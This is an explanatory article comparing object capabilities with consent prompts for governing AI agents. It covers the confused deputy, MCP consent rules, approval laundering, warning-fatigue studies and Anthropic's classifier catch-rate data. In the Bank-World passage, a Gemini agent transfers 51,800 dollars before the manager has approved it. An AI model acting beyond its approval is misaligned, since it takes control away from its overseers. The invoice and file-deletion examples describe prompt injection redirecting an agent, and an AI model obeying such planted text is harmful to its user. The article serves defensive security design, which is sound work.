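# Object capabilities as an alternative to consent prompts for AI agents

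## Capabilities, ambient authority and the confused deputy

In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. A program that holds no capability to a file cannot even request it. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1960s for computers shared by many people. On most computers today, a program may instead do whatever the person running it may do.

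An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps, such as reading mail, editing files or paying bills. It usually runs with all the access of the person who started it. The common safeguard is a consent prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Capabilities, an older idea now applied to agents, give each one access only to the particular things its task requires, so there is less to ask the user about.

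### How an agent acts

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it depends on ordinary software to do things like open a file or move money. The software gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, which are functions that each have a name, a description and some arguments. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of those functions with given arguments. If it produces a tool call, the software runs the function, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer.

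Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting agents to servers that offer tools. A sample request on the official blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) contains the method "tools/call", the tool name "search", the single argument "otters", and the name and version of the client program. The request does not record what prompted the search. The user may have typed the word, or the model may have picked it up from a web page two steps earlier.

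The surrounding software, not the model, supplies the credentials. It holds the user's passwords, cookies or access tokens and attaches them when it runs the function, so the mail server or the bank receives what looks like an ordinary request from the user. The tools page of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them based on its own reading of the context. The page adds that a human SHOULD always be in the loop and able to deny a call. In technical standards, SHOULD marks a strong recommendation, one step short of MUST.

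A model receives its user's request, web pages and strangers' emails all as text. Prompt injection is text in outside material, such as a web page or an email, that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by the software-security company Semgrep, describes how the exposure grows as a client program connects to more MCP servers. An agent connected to a file server, a database, a mailbox and a command shell has all four kinds of access at once. A sentence planted in an email can then set off a shell command, because nothing restricts a request that began in the mailbox to the mail tools.

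### Lists and references

Operating systems faced a version of this problem long before language models. They have to decide which program may touch which file, and the usual way to picture the decision is an access matrix, which Butler Lampson described in 1971. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, give a small one, with three users and three files:

| | /etc/passwd | /u/markm/foo | /etc/motd |
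|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | nothing |
| Bob | read | nothing | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

Each column is an access-control list, stored with the file, that shows who may do what to it. Each row is a list of capabilities, held by the user or program, that shows what that party can reach. Since the nine cells are the same either way, many people concluded that the two schemes are equivalent.

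Miller and colleagues argue that access-control lists and capabilities are not equivalent. The access matrix shows permissions at a single moment, leaving out how a program specifies which file it means and how permissions change over time. An access-control list is stored with the file and points to users, so a program needs a separate way to specify the file, in practice a name shared by everyone on the system. A capability points from the program to the file, so it both identifies the file and grants access to it.

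The direction of the pointer also affects how finely a system can divide access. A list of permitted parties is manageable only if the parties stay the same, so access-control lists in practice name user accounts rather than individual running programs. On an ordinary computer, every program Alice starts, including an AI agent, therefore gets all of her permissions. Under capabilities, a new program can start with only the permissions Alice chooses to give it.

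*What Are Capabilities?* (Habitat Chronicles, 2017), by the programmer Chip Morningstar, uses opening a document in Microsoft Word to show how ambient authority differs from capabilities. When the user picks a document in the file dialog, which the operating system usually provides, the system gives Word the file's pathname as a string. Word then passes the string back and asks the system to open the file. Word could pass any other string instead, and the system would check only whether the user may open the file with that name. In Morningstar's alternative, Word starts with access to nothing. When the user picks a document, the system opens it and gives Word the open file. The user clicks the same things as before, and Word can still ruin that document, but it can't encrypt the rest of the disk or send anything over the network because it has no access to either.

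Unix programs refer to files by pathname and by file descriptor. When a program passes a pathname to open(), the call succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under; the program neither presents nor chooses a credential. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Once the file is open, the program refers to it by a file descriptor, a small number that stands for an entry in a table the system keeps. Any program can write a pathname, but it has to obtain an open file from the system or from another program. Miller and colleagues consider file descriptors nearly object capabilities, falling short mainly because an access-control list governs the channel through which one program passes a descriptor to another.

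The idea behind that table goes back to Dennis and Van Horn, two researchers at MIT, who set it out in 1966 in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's 1984 survey, some earlier machines had similar addressing, but this paper introduced the word "capability". To keep many people's work from interfering when it runs on one computer at the same time, Dennis and Van Horn proposed running each computation inside a "sphere of protection" defined by a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry points to an object and specifies what the computation may do with it. For a segment of memory, the options include reading, executing, and reading plus writing. The entry also records whether the computation owns the object, in which case it may delete the object or let other computations use it. A program refers to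 an entry by its position in the list, such as item 3, so it has no way to refer to anything that isn't listed. Mainstream operating systems nonetheless settled on access-control lists.

### Hardy's compiler

An accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, showed what can go wrong when the name and the permission are supplied separately. Norm Hardy described it in 1988, about eleven years later, and called his story "nearly true" because he had changed some inessential details.

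Hardy recounts in *The Confused Deputy* that the company kept its Fortran compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and optionally name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also gathered statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file named STAT in the same directory. Customers were not meant to write there, so the operators gave the compiler its own permission, the "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its home directory.

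SYSX also held BILL, a file containing the company's billing information. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler requested write access to BILL, and the operating system granted it because the compiler's license covered everything in SYSX. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs, and each one fails. The compiler could refuse to write output to other directories, but customers have good reasons to send it there. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and a person with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse the name BILL, but that would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected, and somebody would have to revise the compiler each time the operators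 added one. The output code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the license. Nobody could have noticed this without examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its license. It was supposed to use the license's authority to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using for each. A program like this is a confused deputy because it has authority of its own that someone without that authority can steer.

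Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or state which of its two authorities it was using for a given request. A request to open BILL under the customer's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and others used kinds of authority that had nothing to do with files. The rules were growing more complicated anyway. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for a program to open a file, they took fourteen "ands" and "ors".

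The compiler's license was too broad, since the compiler never needed to write to BILL. Some retellings lose this point by having the compiler keep the billing file itself. But restricting the license to STAT would only have limited the damage. A customer could still have named STAT as the output file and destroyed the statistics, and Hardy warns anyone attempting a fix that STAT needs protection too. The fault would remain because the compiler would still be applying its own permission to a name that somebody else chose.

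The fix is to pass capabilities to the compiler instead of file names. When the operators install the compiler, they give it a capability to STAT. A customer who wants debugging output passes a capability to the file that should receive it. The compiler writes statistics through the first capability and debugging output through the second, with no name lookup or permission check at that stage. A customer who cannot write to BILL has no capability to it and so cannot pass one to the compiler. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe the same fix in Unix terms. A small launcher program with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the launcher runs with the customer's access, it cannot open the billing file, so the attempt fails before the compiler does anything.

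This works because passing a reference from one program to another always passes the permission with it, while a name can be passed without the permission. The deputy must still keep track of what each capability is for, since Miller and colleagues point out that a program holding several can go wrong if it tries each one until one works. A compiler keeps track of this with two variables in its source code. Whether the solution also works for a language model, which processes one mixed stream of text, is a separate question.

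### How a program comes to hold a reference

If access depends on holding references, the rules for acquiring them are the whole security policy. Miller (2006) states these rules for object capabilities in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral dissertation at Johns Hopkins University. An object capability is a reference to an object in a running program, and each object is a piece of code with private data. An object can affect other objects only by sending them messages, and it can send messages only to objects it has references to.

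An object B can come to hold a reference to another object C in four ways. In initial conditions, B already holds the reference when the analysis begins. In parenthood, B creates C and at that moment is the only object that can reach it. In endowment, an object A that already refers to C creates B with that reference built in. In introduction, an object A that has references to both B and C sends B a message that includes its reference to C. Miller stresses that introduction requires A to be able to reach both objects and to choose to share the reference.

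These are the only four ways to obtain a reference, so "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references joins two groups of objects, none ever will, because no object can introduce them. An engineer can therefore draw the references as a graph and find an upper limit on what a program could ever reach, without knowing what its code does. This is useful when the program contains a language model, whose behaviour nobody can establish by reading it.

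The limit holds only if programs cannot get around it. C++ fails because a program can turn an ordinary integer into a pointer and so forge a reference. Java in its usual form also fails because its static variables let objects interact without any reference passing between them. Miller also distinguishes references from plain data such as numbers. Anyone who can work out a number can have it without permission, even if it is somebody's private key. A bank account number is also plain data.

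### An invoice for 1,240 dollars

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an AI assistant to pay a 1,240-dollar invoice that has arrived by mail. The invoice is real and comes from a supplier the firm has used for years. But an attacker has tampered with the mail, adding a line that says the supplier has changed banks and payment should go to a different account, which belongs to the attacker.

In the first version of this example, the assistant works with ambient authority. It has a tool for reading mail and a payment tool that takes an account number and an amount. The owner logged in to the bank that morning, and the software around the model holds the session. The model reads the mail, including the planted line, and emits a tool call to pay 1,240 dollars to the attacker's account. The software attaches the owner's session and sends the request. The bank checks whether the owner may make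 this payment. She may pay anyone, so the bank sends the money, even though no check has malfunctioned.

This case closely matches Hardy's story. The account number corresponds to the file name, and the bank session corresponds to the home files license. One difference is that the customer who ran the compiler at Tymshare also supplied the bad name, whereas here the person giving the orders is the victim, and the account number comes from a third party whose only access to the firm is getting text into its mail.

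In the capability version of this example, the owner picks the supplier from her list of saved payees, in a window that the bank's software draws. The bank's software then creates an object that can only pay a given amount to that supplier's account, and passes the assistant a reference to it. The assistant has no other access to the bank, and its payment tool now takes only an amount. Strictly, the software around the model holds the reference, because the model handles only text, and the model's tool call triggers its use.

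The model reads the same mail and may well treat the planted line as true, but it has no call argument in which to put the attacker's account number. Nor can the assistant gain a reference to that account in any of the four possible ways. It held none at the start, and whoever set it up endowed it with none. It cannot create a payee, because it holds no object that makes payees. Nobody introduces it to one, because an account number in a mail is only data. The assistant can therefore pay the 1,240 dollars only to the supplier.

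The reference fixes the payee, so the model no longer chooses who gets paid. But unless the object also limits the amount and the number of payments, the planted line could still lead the model to overpay the supplier, by sending 12,400 dollars or by making the same payment three times. The owner could also have picked the wrong payee.

Semgrep describes a similar case with files. An agent asked to summarise quarterly reports receives a capability that lets it read one folder for a few minutes. One report contains a planted instruction to delete all files. The agent tries to do so, but the server refuses because the agent holds no capability for deletion. Like the invoice example, this illustrates a design and does not report a test result.

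### Five ways of governing an agent

Designers have five main ways to decide what the assistant with the invoice may do. They can use consent prompts, which ask the user to allow or refuse each risky step. They can use an automated reviewer, a separate program and often another language model, to allow or block each proposed step. They can run the agent in an operating-system sandbox, which limits the files, network and processes the agent can reach. They can rely on OAuth scopes and signed tokens. OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorize one application to act for her at another service, a scope is a string that names a class of permitted operations, and a signed token is a credential whose stated limits the service can verify. Finally, they can use object capabilities, giving the agent references only to the particular objects its task requires.

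## The case for asking the user

In the invoice example, a consent prompt could have stopped the payment to the attacker without any change at the bank. Before paying, the software around the model would show the owner the amount and the account number and wait for her answer. She might remember that the supplier has used the same bank for years, or phone to check.

Defenders of prompts start from the fact that the user knows things the program doesn't. A genuine change of bank and a fraudulent one can look identical in an email, so a program that reads only the email can't reliably tell them apart. The user can draw on information that never reached the computer. She also knows what she meant by "pay this invoice", and whether she would have accepted a new account or a late fee.

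An approval also establishes who is responsible. Firms relied on this long before AI agents, by having one employee prepare a payment and another sign it. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of simulated banking work, includes a case in which an agent must get a manager's approval before releasing money from a reserve. In one run, an agent using a Gemini model received approval for 51,800 dollars at 09:34:52 and transferred the money about five minutes later. The bank's journal records what the manager agreed to and when. But if the manager couldn't understand the request, her approval shifts the blame to her without adding a check.

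Prompts are also easy to add. The host, the application that runs the model and deals with the user, has the tool's name and arguments before it makes a call, so it can display them and wait for the user's approval. Neither the tool nor the service behind it has to change. The capability version of the invoice example needed the bank to build an object that can pay only one supplier, which a small firm can't do for the bank.

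Prompts can also cover actions that nobody foresaw, because a host that asks by default sends the user anything not on its list of permitted actions. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks before every action in its default mode, and Google's Gemini CLI does so in its restricted mode. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode let operations inside a sandbox run freely and ask only about those that cross its boundary. The case for prompts is probably strongest when they are limited in this way, since people pay less attention to a question the more often they see it.

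### Consent in the Model Context Protocol

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the people who build software with it are responsible for obtaining users' consent. The November 2025 revision of the specification lists "User Consent and Control" first among its key principles, under which users "must explicitly consent to and understand" access to their data. This "must" is in lower case, and by convention only the capitalised forms have a defined force in technical standards. The tools page uses a capitalised SHOULD for keeping a human in the loop, but SHOULD allows exceptions.

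The latest revision of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026 (Granados, 2026). It removes sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every request must now carry the protocol version and a list of the features its client supports.

A server can reject a message that breaks formatting rules like these, but it has no comparable way to check for consent. The sample search for "otters" contained no record of a user's answer, and a host could send the same request whether or not it had asked the user. A server can try to ask the user itself through a feature called elicitation, but clients don't have to support it, and the question still has to go through the client.

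The host therefore decides whether to ask and whether a refusal stops anything. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) classifies approvals on this basis. A "pre-execution gate" lets the software pause an action before it has any effect, while "observe only" means the software receives its evidence after the action has run or the agent has aborted. An audit log might show an approval in both cases, but only the gate could have prevented harm.

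### What "always allow" stores

*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that asked to run one command in the source code of Vite, a tool for building websites. The command used pnpm, a package manager, to install everything the project depends on. The approval record contained the exact command.

A prompt like this begins when the model emits a tool call containing the command. The host compares the call with its stored rules. If no rule matches, the host pauses the agent, shows the user the command and offers answers such as "allow once" and "always allow".

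If the user chooses "allow once", the host runs that call and stores no rule, so the same command will bring up the prompt again. If she chooses "always allow", the host stores a rule and runs later calls that match it without asking. How much the rule covers depends on what the host wrote down. Here are three possible rules that it could store after the same click, with their effects on later calls:

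| Stored rule | The same install again | Adding a new package with pnpm | Deleting a folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| This exact command | runs | asks | asks |
| Any command starting with "pnpm" | runs | runs | asks |
| Any use of the command shell | runs | runs | runs |

The host may discard the rule when the session ends or save it in a settings file. A saved rule can still apply weeks later, when the user has forgotten about it and the agent is working on something else.

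Broad rules are a practical concern. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a study of 16 people who used AI agents. In the comparison interface, "Always Allow" gave unrestricted use of a tool. The study's own system, ConLeash, limited each such grant to a boundary, such as a particular resource, and asked again when a call went beyond it. Participants chose "Always Allow" more often under ConLeash, and earlier answers let 41.9 percent of tool calls through without a new question. A study of 16 people recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn can't show how this would go over months of real work, but the result suggests that a host can ask less often without granting unrestricted use of a tool.

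One answer can also change how the host treats later steps. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes how Claude Code can propose a plan before it starts work, and how the option the user picks when approving the plan sets the mode for the steps that follow. She reviews each edit if she picks "Yes, manually approve edits", while the model determines when to prompt her if she picks "Yes, and use auto mode".

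### When the action differs from the approval

A prompt protects the user only if the host does what she approved. Xiaoqi Weng calls this property "consent integrity" in *What You Approve Is What Executes* (2026).

Another Gemini run in *Bank-World* shows that an agent can take an action the user would approve before she has authorized it. The manager approved a release of 43,650 dollars at 09:25. The agent then found evidence that supported releasing 51,800 dollars and submitted a new request. It checked and saw that this request was still pending, but transferred the larger sum anyway at 09:38:59. The manager approved the new request about three minutes later. She evidently had no objection to the amount, but nobody had authorized it when the agent made the transfer, and the benchmark scored the run zero.

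The host can fix this by binding each approval to one exact action. It computes a fingerprint of the tool call, a short value that changes if any argument changes, and stores the user's answer with it. Just before running the call, the host computes the fingerprint again and refuses if the two differ. With this check on the transfer tool, an approval to transfer $43,650 could not have been used to transfer $51,800.

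If an agent writes the text of its own consent prompt, a misled agent can describe a payment to an attacker as a payment to the supplier. Wang's *Approval Laundering* (2026) discusses a design that avoids this, the Verifiable Action Card. Its software builds the prompt from the pending action itself and displays it in a part of the browser that the agent can't imitate. At execution, the software compares fields such as the recipient and the amount with the ones the user approved. Wang's own proposal, the Approval Token, uses an authenticated credential to tie a particular human approval to the action.

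An approval may not cover a later action if circumstances have changed, even if the arguments are identical. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes EffectMatch, which turns an approval into a right to act once, under the conditions that held when the user gave it. Suppose a user approves payment of invoice 4711, and the firm then blocks the vendor. The approval no longer permits the payment, although the invoice and amount are unchanged. Because each approval works only once, an agent also can't use it to pay the same invoice three times.

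These ideas have begun to reach products. In September 2026 Microsoft accepted "an action-bound, fail-closed approval protocol" for its agent governance toolkit, according to a reference in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026). A fail-closed protocol blocks the action when it cannot confirm the approval.

### Effects that the prompt leaves out

Binding the arguments does not help when the user cannot tell from them what will happen. In the Vite example, the host ran exactly the command in the approval record. The package manager then ran another script specified in the project's configuration and wrote a file in the workspace. Zhang and colleagues call this approval laundering because the record correctly identifies the command but leaves out some of its effects. This can happen without an attacker, but an attacker who can edit the project's configuration can also exploit it.

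The researchers compared 111 approval records with traces of what ran afterwards, sorting the effects into six broad kinds, such as changing files or using the network. In 40 cases the record omitted at least one kind of effect. General knowledge of what each command does, for instance that installing packages writes files, reduced the number to 17. Reading the project's own configuration in advance reduced it to 13. The researchers built many of the tests around commands that set off further steps, so the 40 cases are not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. They found the same problem in 10 of 11 runs on public software projects, but they had also picked those projects for having such steps.

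No reviewer, human or automated, can always decide correctly from the record alone. Two installs can have identical records even though one only starts a process and the other also runs an attacker's script that writes files. If the reviewer should allow the first and question the second, the record gives no basis for treating them differently, and choosing at random doesn't help. To get both right, the reviewer needs more information before the command runs.

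Zhang and colleagues propose adding a forecast to the approval. Software reads the project's configuration, predicts which kinds of effect the command will have, and stores the prediction with the record before anyone decides whether to approve the command. In a test on 17 workflows, this cut the number of effects missing from the records from 10 to 3. Forecasting can also create extra requests for approval, and the categories are coarse. The user may learn that a command will change files, but not which files or whether they matter.

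A series of harmless steps can also add up to something the user has forbidden. An agent might be allowed to read a salary file and to write to a contractor, but not to send the contractor the salaries. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a ledger that tracks where data came from and shows the user what the pending step would complete. People using it approved fewer unsafe actions, understood more and decided faster than people who saw the same evidence as a log. The sample was too small to be sure of the difference in approval rates.

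### Apple's new prompts for the Mac

Apple is now trying to improve the prompts through which Mac users give agents access. Its main concern is Full Disk Access, a permission that gives an app access to nearly everything on the computer, including mail, messages and browsing data. Apple intended it for apps such as backup software. Shivam (2026) points out in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* that an agent with the same permission can also interpret what it reads and act on it.

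In a note to developers in October 2026, Apple complained that some of them were using Full Disk Access "without users' full knowledge and understanding". Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* connects the note with a dispute over Muse, Meta's AI agent. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, found that the Muse app could read his messages although he thought he had refused. Meta replied that he must have opted in. If Meta is right, the prompt made Aten responsible, as defenders of prompts intend, even though he didn't know what he had agreed to.

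In November, in the second test version of macOS 27.3, Apple split one broad permission to separate assistive technology from apps that automate other apps. IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* gives the example of a user who lets an agent work with Mail but not Messages. She can also require the agent to ask each time. Apple also added a menu bar indicator that appears while one app controls another, and file access screens that encourage users to choose particular folders. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports that Apple told developers to prepare for users who grant only part of what an app requests. Permissions that users granted earlier remain valid.

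Users can still grant Full Disk Access, after a much sterner warning. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* reports that the new screen tells them the Mac "will not be able to protect your data" from the app. They must then review and accept what the app will be able to do, such as reading, changing, deleting and exporting all their data.

Some developers think Apple is working on the wrong part of the problem. Wojciech Kulik counted nine clicks to grant the automation permission, according to the German site ifun.de in *macOS 27.3* (2026). He also objects that the warnings mix what the permission allows with what an abusive app might manage to do. They mention personal files, although this permission does not directly open protected files. Other developers want narrower permissions, such as read-only or expiring access, instead of more warnings,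 according to an earlier ifun.de article also titled *macOS 27.3*. A file-search tool may need only the locations of files, yet it sometimes has to request their contents as well. Even if the warning is clear, the user can't grant access to the locations alone when the operating system has no such permission.

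## How people respond to permission prompts

Apple's sterner warning can protect Mac users only if they read it, understand it and are willing to say no. Long before AI agents arrived, researchers measured how often people do this with phone apps and web browsers. In August 2026, Anthropic added data on Claude Code.

### Install screens on Android

Just before installing an app, Android phones in 2011 listed the permissions it requested, and the user had to accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users reached through advertisements on their phones, then observed and interviewed 25 others in person.

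In the survey, 17.5 percent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People may overstate their caution, so the researchers also had the interview group install a coupon app on their own phones and say aloud what they were considering. The researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and did not mention security. Of the 24 participants they counted, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but didn't look, and ten did not know it existed. Three of those who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped.

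Understanding was also poor. Of 302 survey respondents who answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow, eight got all three right. To get a question right, a respondent had to tick every correct choice and no wrong one, but about half of all answers included something correct. The screen's layout may have misled people. The permission to "directly call phone numbers" appeared under a much larger heading, "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought the permission let an app charge their credit card as thought it let an app place calls.

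These percentages don't apply directly to agents. An agent usually asks about one action in the middle of a task, so the user has more context than she would on an install screen. But agent prompts are probably harder to understand. Android had 134 permissions, which a user could in principle learn, whereas a shell command can be almost anything. Android users could also get help from other people. Six of the 25 interviewees had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles, and Felt and colleagues hoped that the careful minority could protect everyone else this way, but nobody has reviewed a command that an agent has just written.

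### Warnings in web browsers

People do much better with some browser warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) counted how Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share usage data responded to 25.4 million warnings during ordinary browsing. The table gives the click-through rates, the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the page.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
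|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Unverified connection (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The malware and phishing warnings came from a list of dangerous sites that was almost always right. SSL warnings appear when a browser can't verify a site's identity. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but often the operator has just misconfigured the site. A user who has seen many of these false alarms has some reason to dismiss the next warning.

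Chrome repeated its SSL warning on every visit, while Firefox by default remembered the user's decision. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who turns back from one badly configured site but visits another nine times. Her click-through rate is 90 percent in Chrome and 50 percent in Firefox, although she did the same thing in both. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright, with no option to continue, which could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers. So the gap doesn't mean that Chrome users were half as attentive.

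Comparing warnings within Chrome gives better evidence of fatigue. The most common SSL error made up 56 percent of the warnings, and users clicked through it 82 percent of the time, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 18 percent, and users clicked through those 57 percent of the time, and more slowly. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, though the common error also tends to appear on every visit to the same site, so some users had probably already decided what to do about it.

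Making a warning harder to dismiss did not seem to help much. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often. Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks, and 84 percent of the people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as they have to. If they are right, the nine clicks a developer counted on the new macOS automation permission will annoy users more than protect them.

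Technical skill may not make people more likely to heed warnings. Linux users clicked through Firefox's phishing warning 35 percent of the time, against 9 percent for Windows users, even though Linux offers no special protection against phishing. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warning, so it is not general. Still, people who run coding agents probably have more in common with the Linux users than with the Windows users.

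Two differences between browser warnings and agent prompts matter when applying these results to agents. A user who heeds a browser warning loses one web page, while a user who refuses an agent's command holds up work she asked for. A browser also shows a malware warning because there is evidence against that particular site, whereas an agent in its default mode asks because the command isn't on its list of permitted actions.

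### Habituation

Habituation is the decline in attention to a prompt as it is repeated. Most early studies inferred it from behaviour. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues looked for it with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015). Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with each repetition. They also designed a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance each time, and found that people habituated to it much less. *From Warning to Wallpaper*, a later article on the same idea, reports brain scans of 25 people.

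In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eyes on five consecutive days to see whether attention to warnings recovers after a rest. Attention recovered partly overnight but still fell over the week. Warnings that changed, for example by turning red, carrying a symbol, jiggling or growing, held attention better than unchanging ones throughout. The researchers conclude that habituation is an automatic brain response rather than wilful carelessness. If so, telling users to pay more attention to their agent's prompts will probably achieve little.

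However, someone whose brain responds less to a familiar warning may still recognise it at a glance and answer correctly. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) therefore also measured decisions in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps from it on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. The students believed that the store had no connection with the researchers. They were told to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and had to pass a quiz on the list before starting.

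At the start, the students rejected 87 percent of the risky requests. After three weeks, those who saw a warning with a fixed design rejected 55 percent, while those who saw a changing design rejected 76 percent. The analysis covered 102 students, after 32 others had dropped out early on.

Of the older studies, this experiment probably used warnings most like an agent's prompts. The quiz rules out ignorance as the cause of the decline, and the students saw fewer than five warnings a day, which rules out too many prompts. The permissions in the warning varied from app to app, much as the command varies from one agent prompt to the next, but people still stopped noticing the dangerous ones when the box around them looked the same.

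The students' task was easier than an agent user's in two ways. More than a third of the warnings they saw listed a risky permission, so they regularly practiced saying no. A developer may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a harmful one appears and, unlike the students, has no list of four things to look for.

### What users of Claude Code approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company stopped asking users for permission by default on most individual and team plans. In auto mode, an automated reviewer called a classifier checks each tool call in place of the user. The article reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reviewing each command.

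The approval rate alone can't show whether users review prompts carefully. If one prompt in a hundred deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent, which is more than actual users approve. Anthropic says that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Safety depends on the catch rate, the share of harmful commands that users refuse, and measuring it requires knowing which commands were harmful.

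As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed any shell command. Another 43 percent had a rule for an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or start any other program. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

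Many users also turned the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62 percent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. This can be sensible for a developer working on a disposable virtual machine, who has little to lose, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the sessions were of that kind. Either way, a large part of the work that the prompts are supposed to govern happens without them.

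### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

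The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. The classifier, judging the same commands, blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that only the classifier blocked the command in 800 cases, and only the tester did in 6. The rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
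| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, or about 5 percent (right-hand side of the table). In this setting, having a person approve every command after the classifier would have added very little protection. A person who saw only a few doubtful cases might do better, but the experiment didn't test that.

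Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, blocking about 17 percent of those that came early and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed level. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different points in their sessions. Anthropic doesn't say whether the study chose those points at random. If it didn't, some of the decline could be because testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach their fiftieth.

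Another reason for caution is that Anthropic sells the product that the result favours, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Simon Willison, a programmer who often writes about agent security, responded the next day in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that the classifier beats constant manual approval. He also points out that the classifier missed 11 percent of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

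The testers had no stake in the code. Approving a command that deletes files may not be a mistake if the files belong to nobody and the environment will disappear at the end of the day. Research on browsers suggests that having a stake affects how people respond to warnings. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of SSL warnings in which 46 percent of participants later said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another, by Schechter and colleagues, 53 percent of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's site, compared with 36 percent of those logging in to their own accounts.

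It is also unclear how well the testers could read a shell command. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text, but the caption of a chart that Willison reproduces describes them as developers. The experiment also comes with no figure for how often people or the classifier blocked safe commands, which a proper comparison would need. Without it, a reviewer that blocked every command would score 1,053 out of 1,053, even though it would be useless in practice.

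An older experiment makes the low catch rate less surprising. Vance and colleagues summarise a study that Bravo-Lillo and others ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After a rapid series of identical dialogs, only 14 percent of users immediately noticed that the text had changed. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to about a third of its earlier level, which is close to the fall from 17 to 5 percent among Anthropic's testers. The Mechanical Turk participants had no stake in the outcome either, so both results could have the same bias.

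The 13.6 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how a developer would respond when working on her own code. But greater care with their own code probably doesn't explain the whole gap between people and the classifier. Even if people were twice as likely to catch such commands in their own projects, they would catch about 27 percent of them, and Anthropic's figures from real sessions also favour the classifier.

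### What a catch rate means over a day

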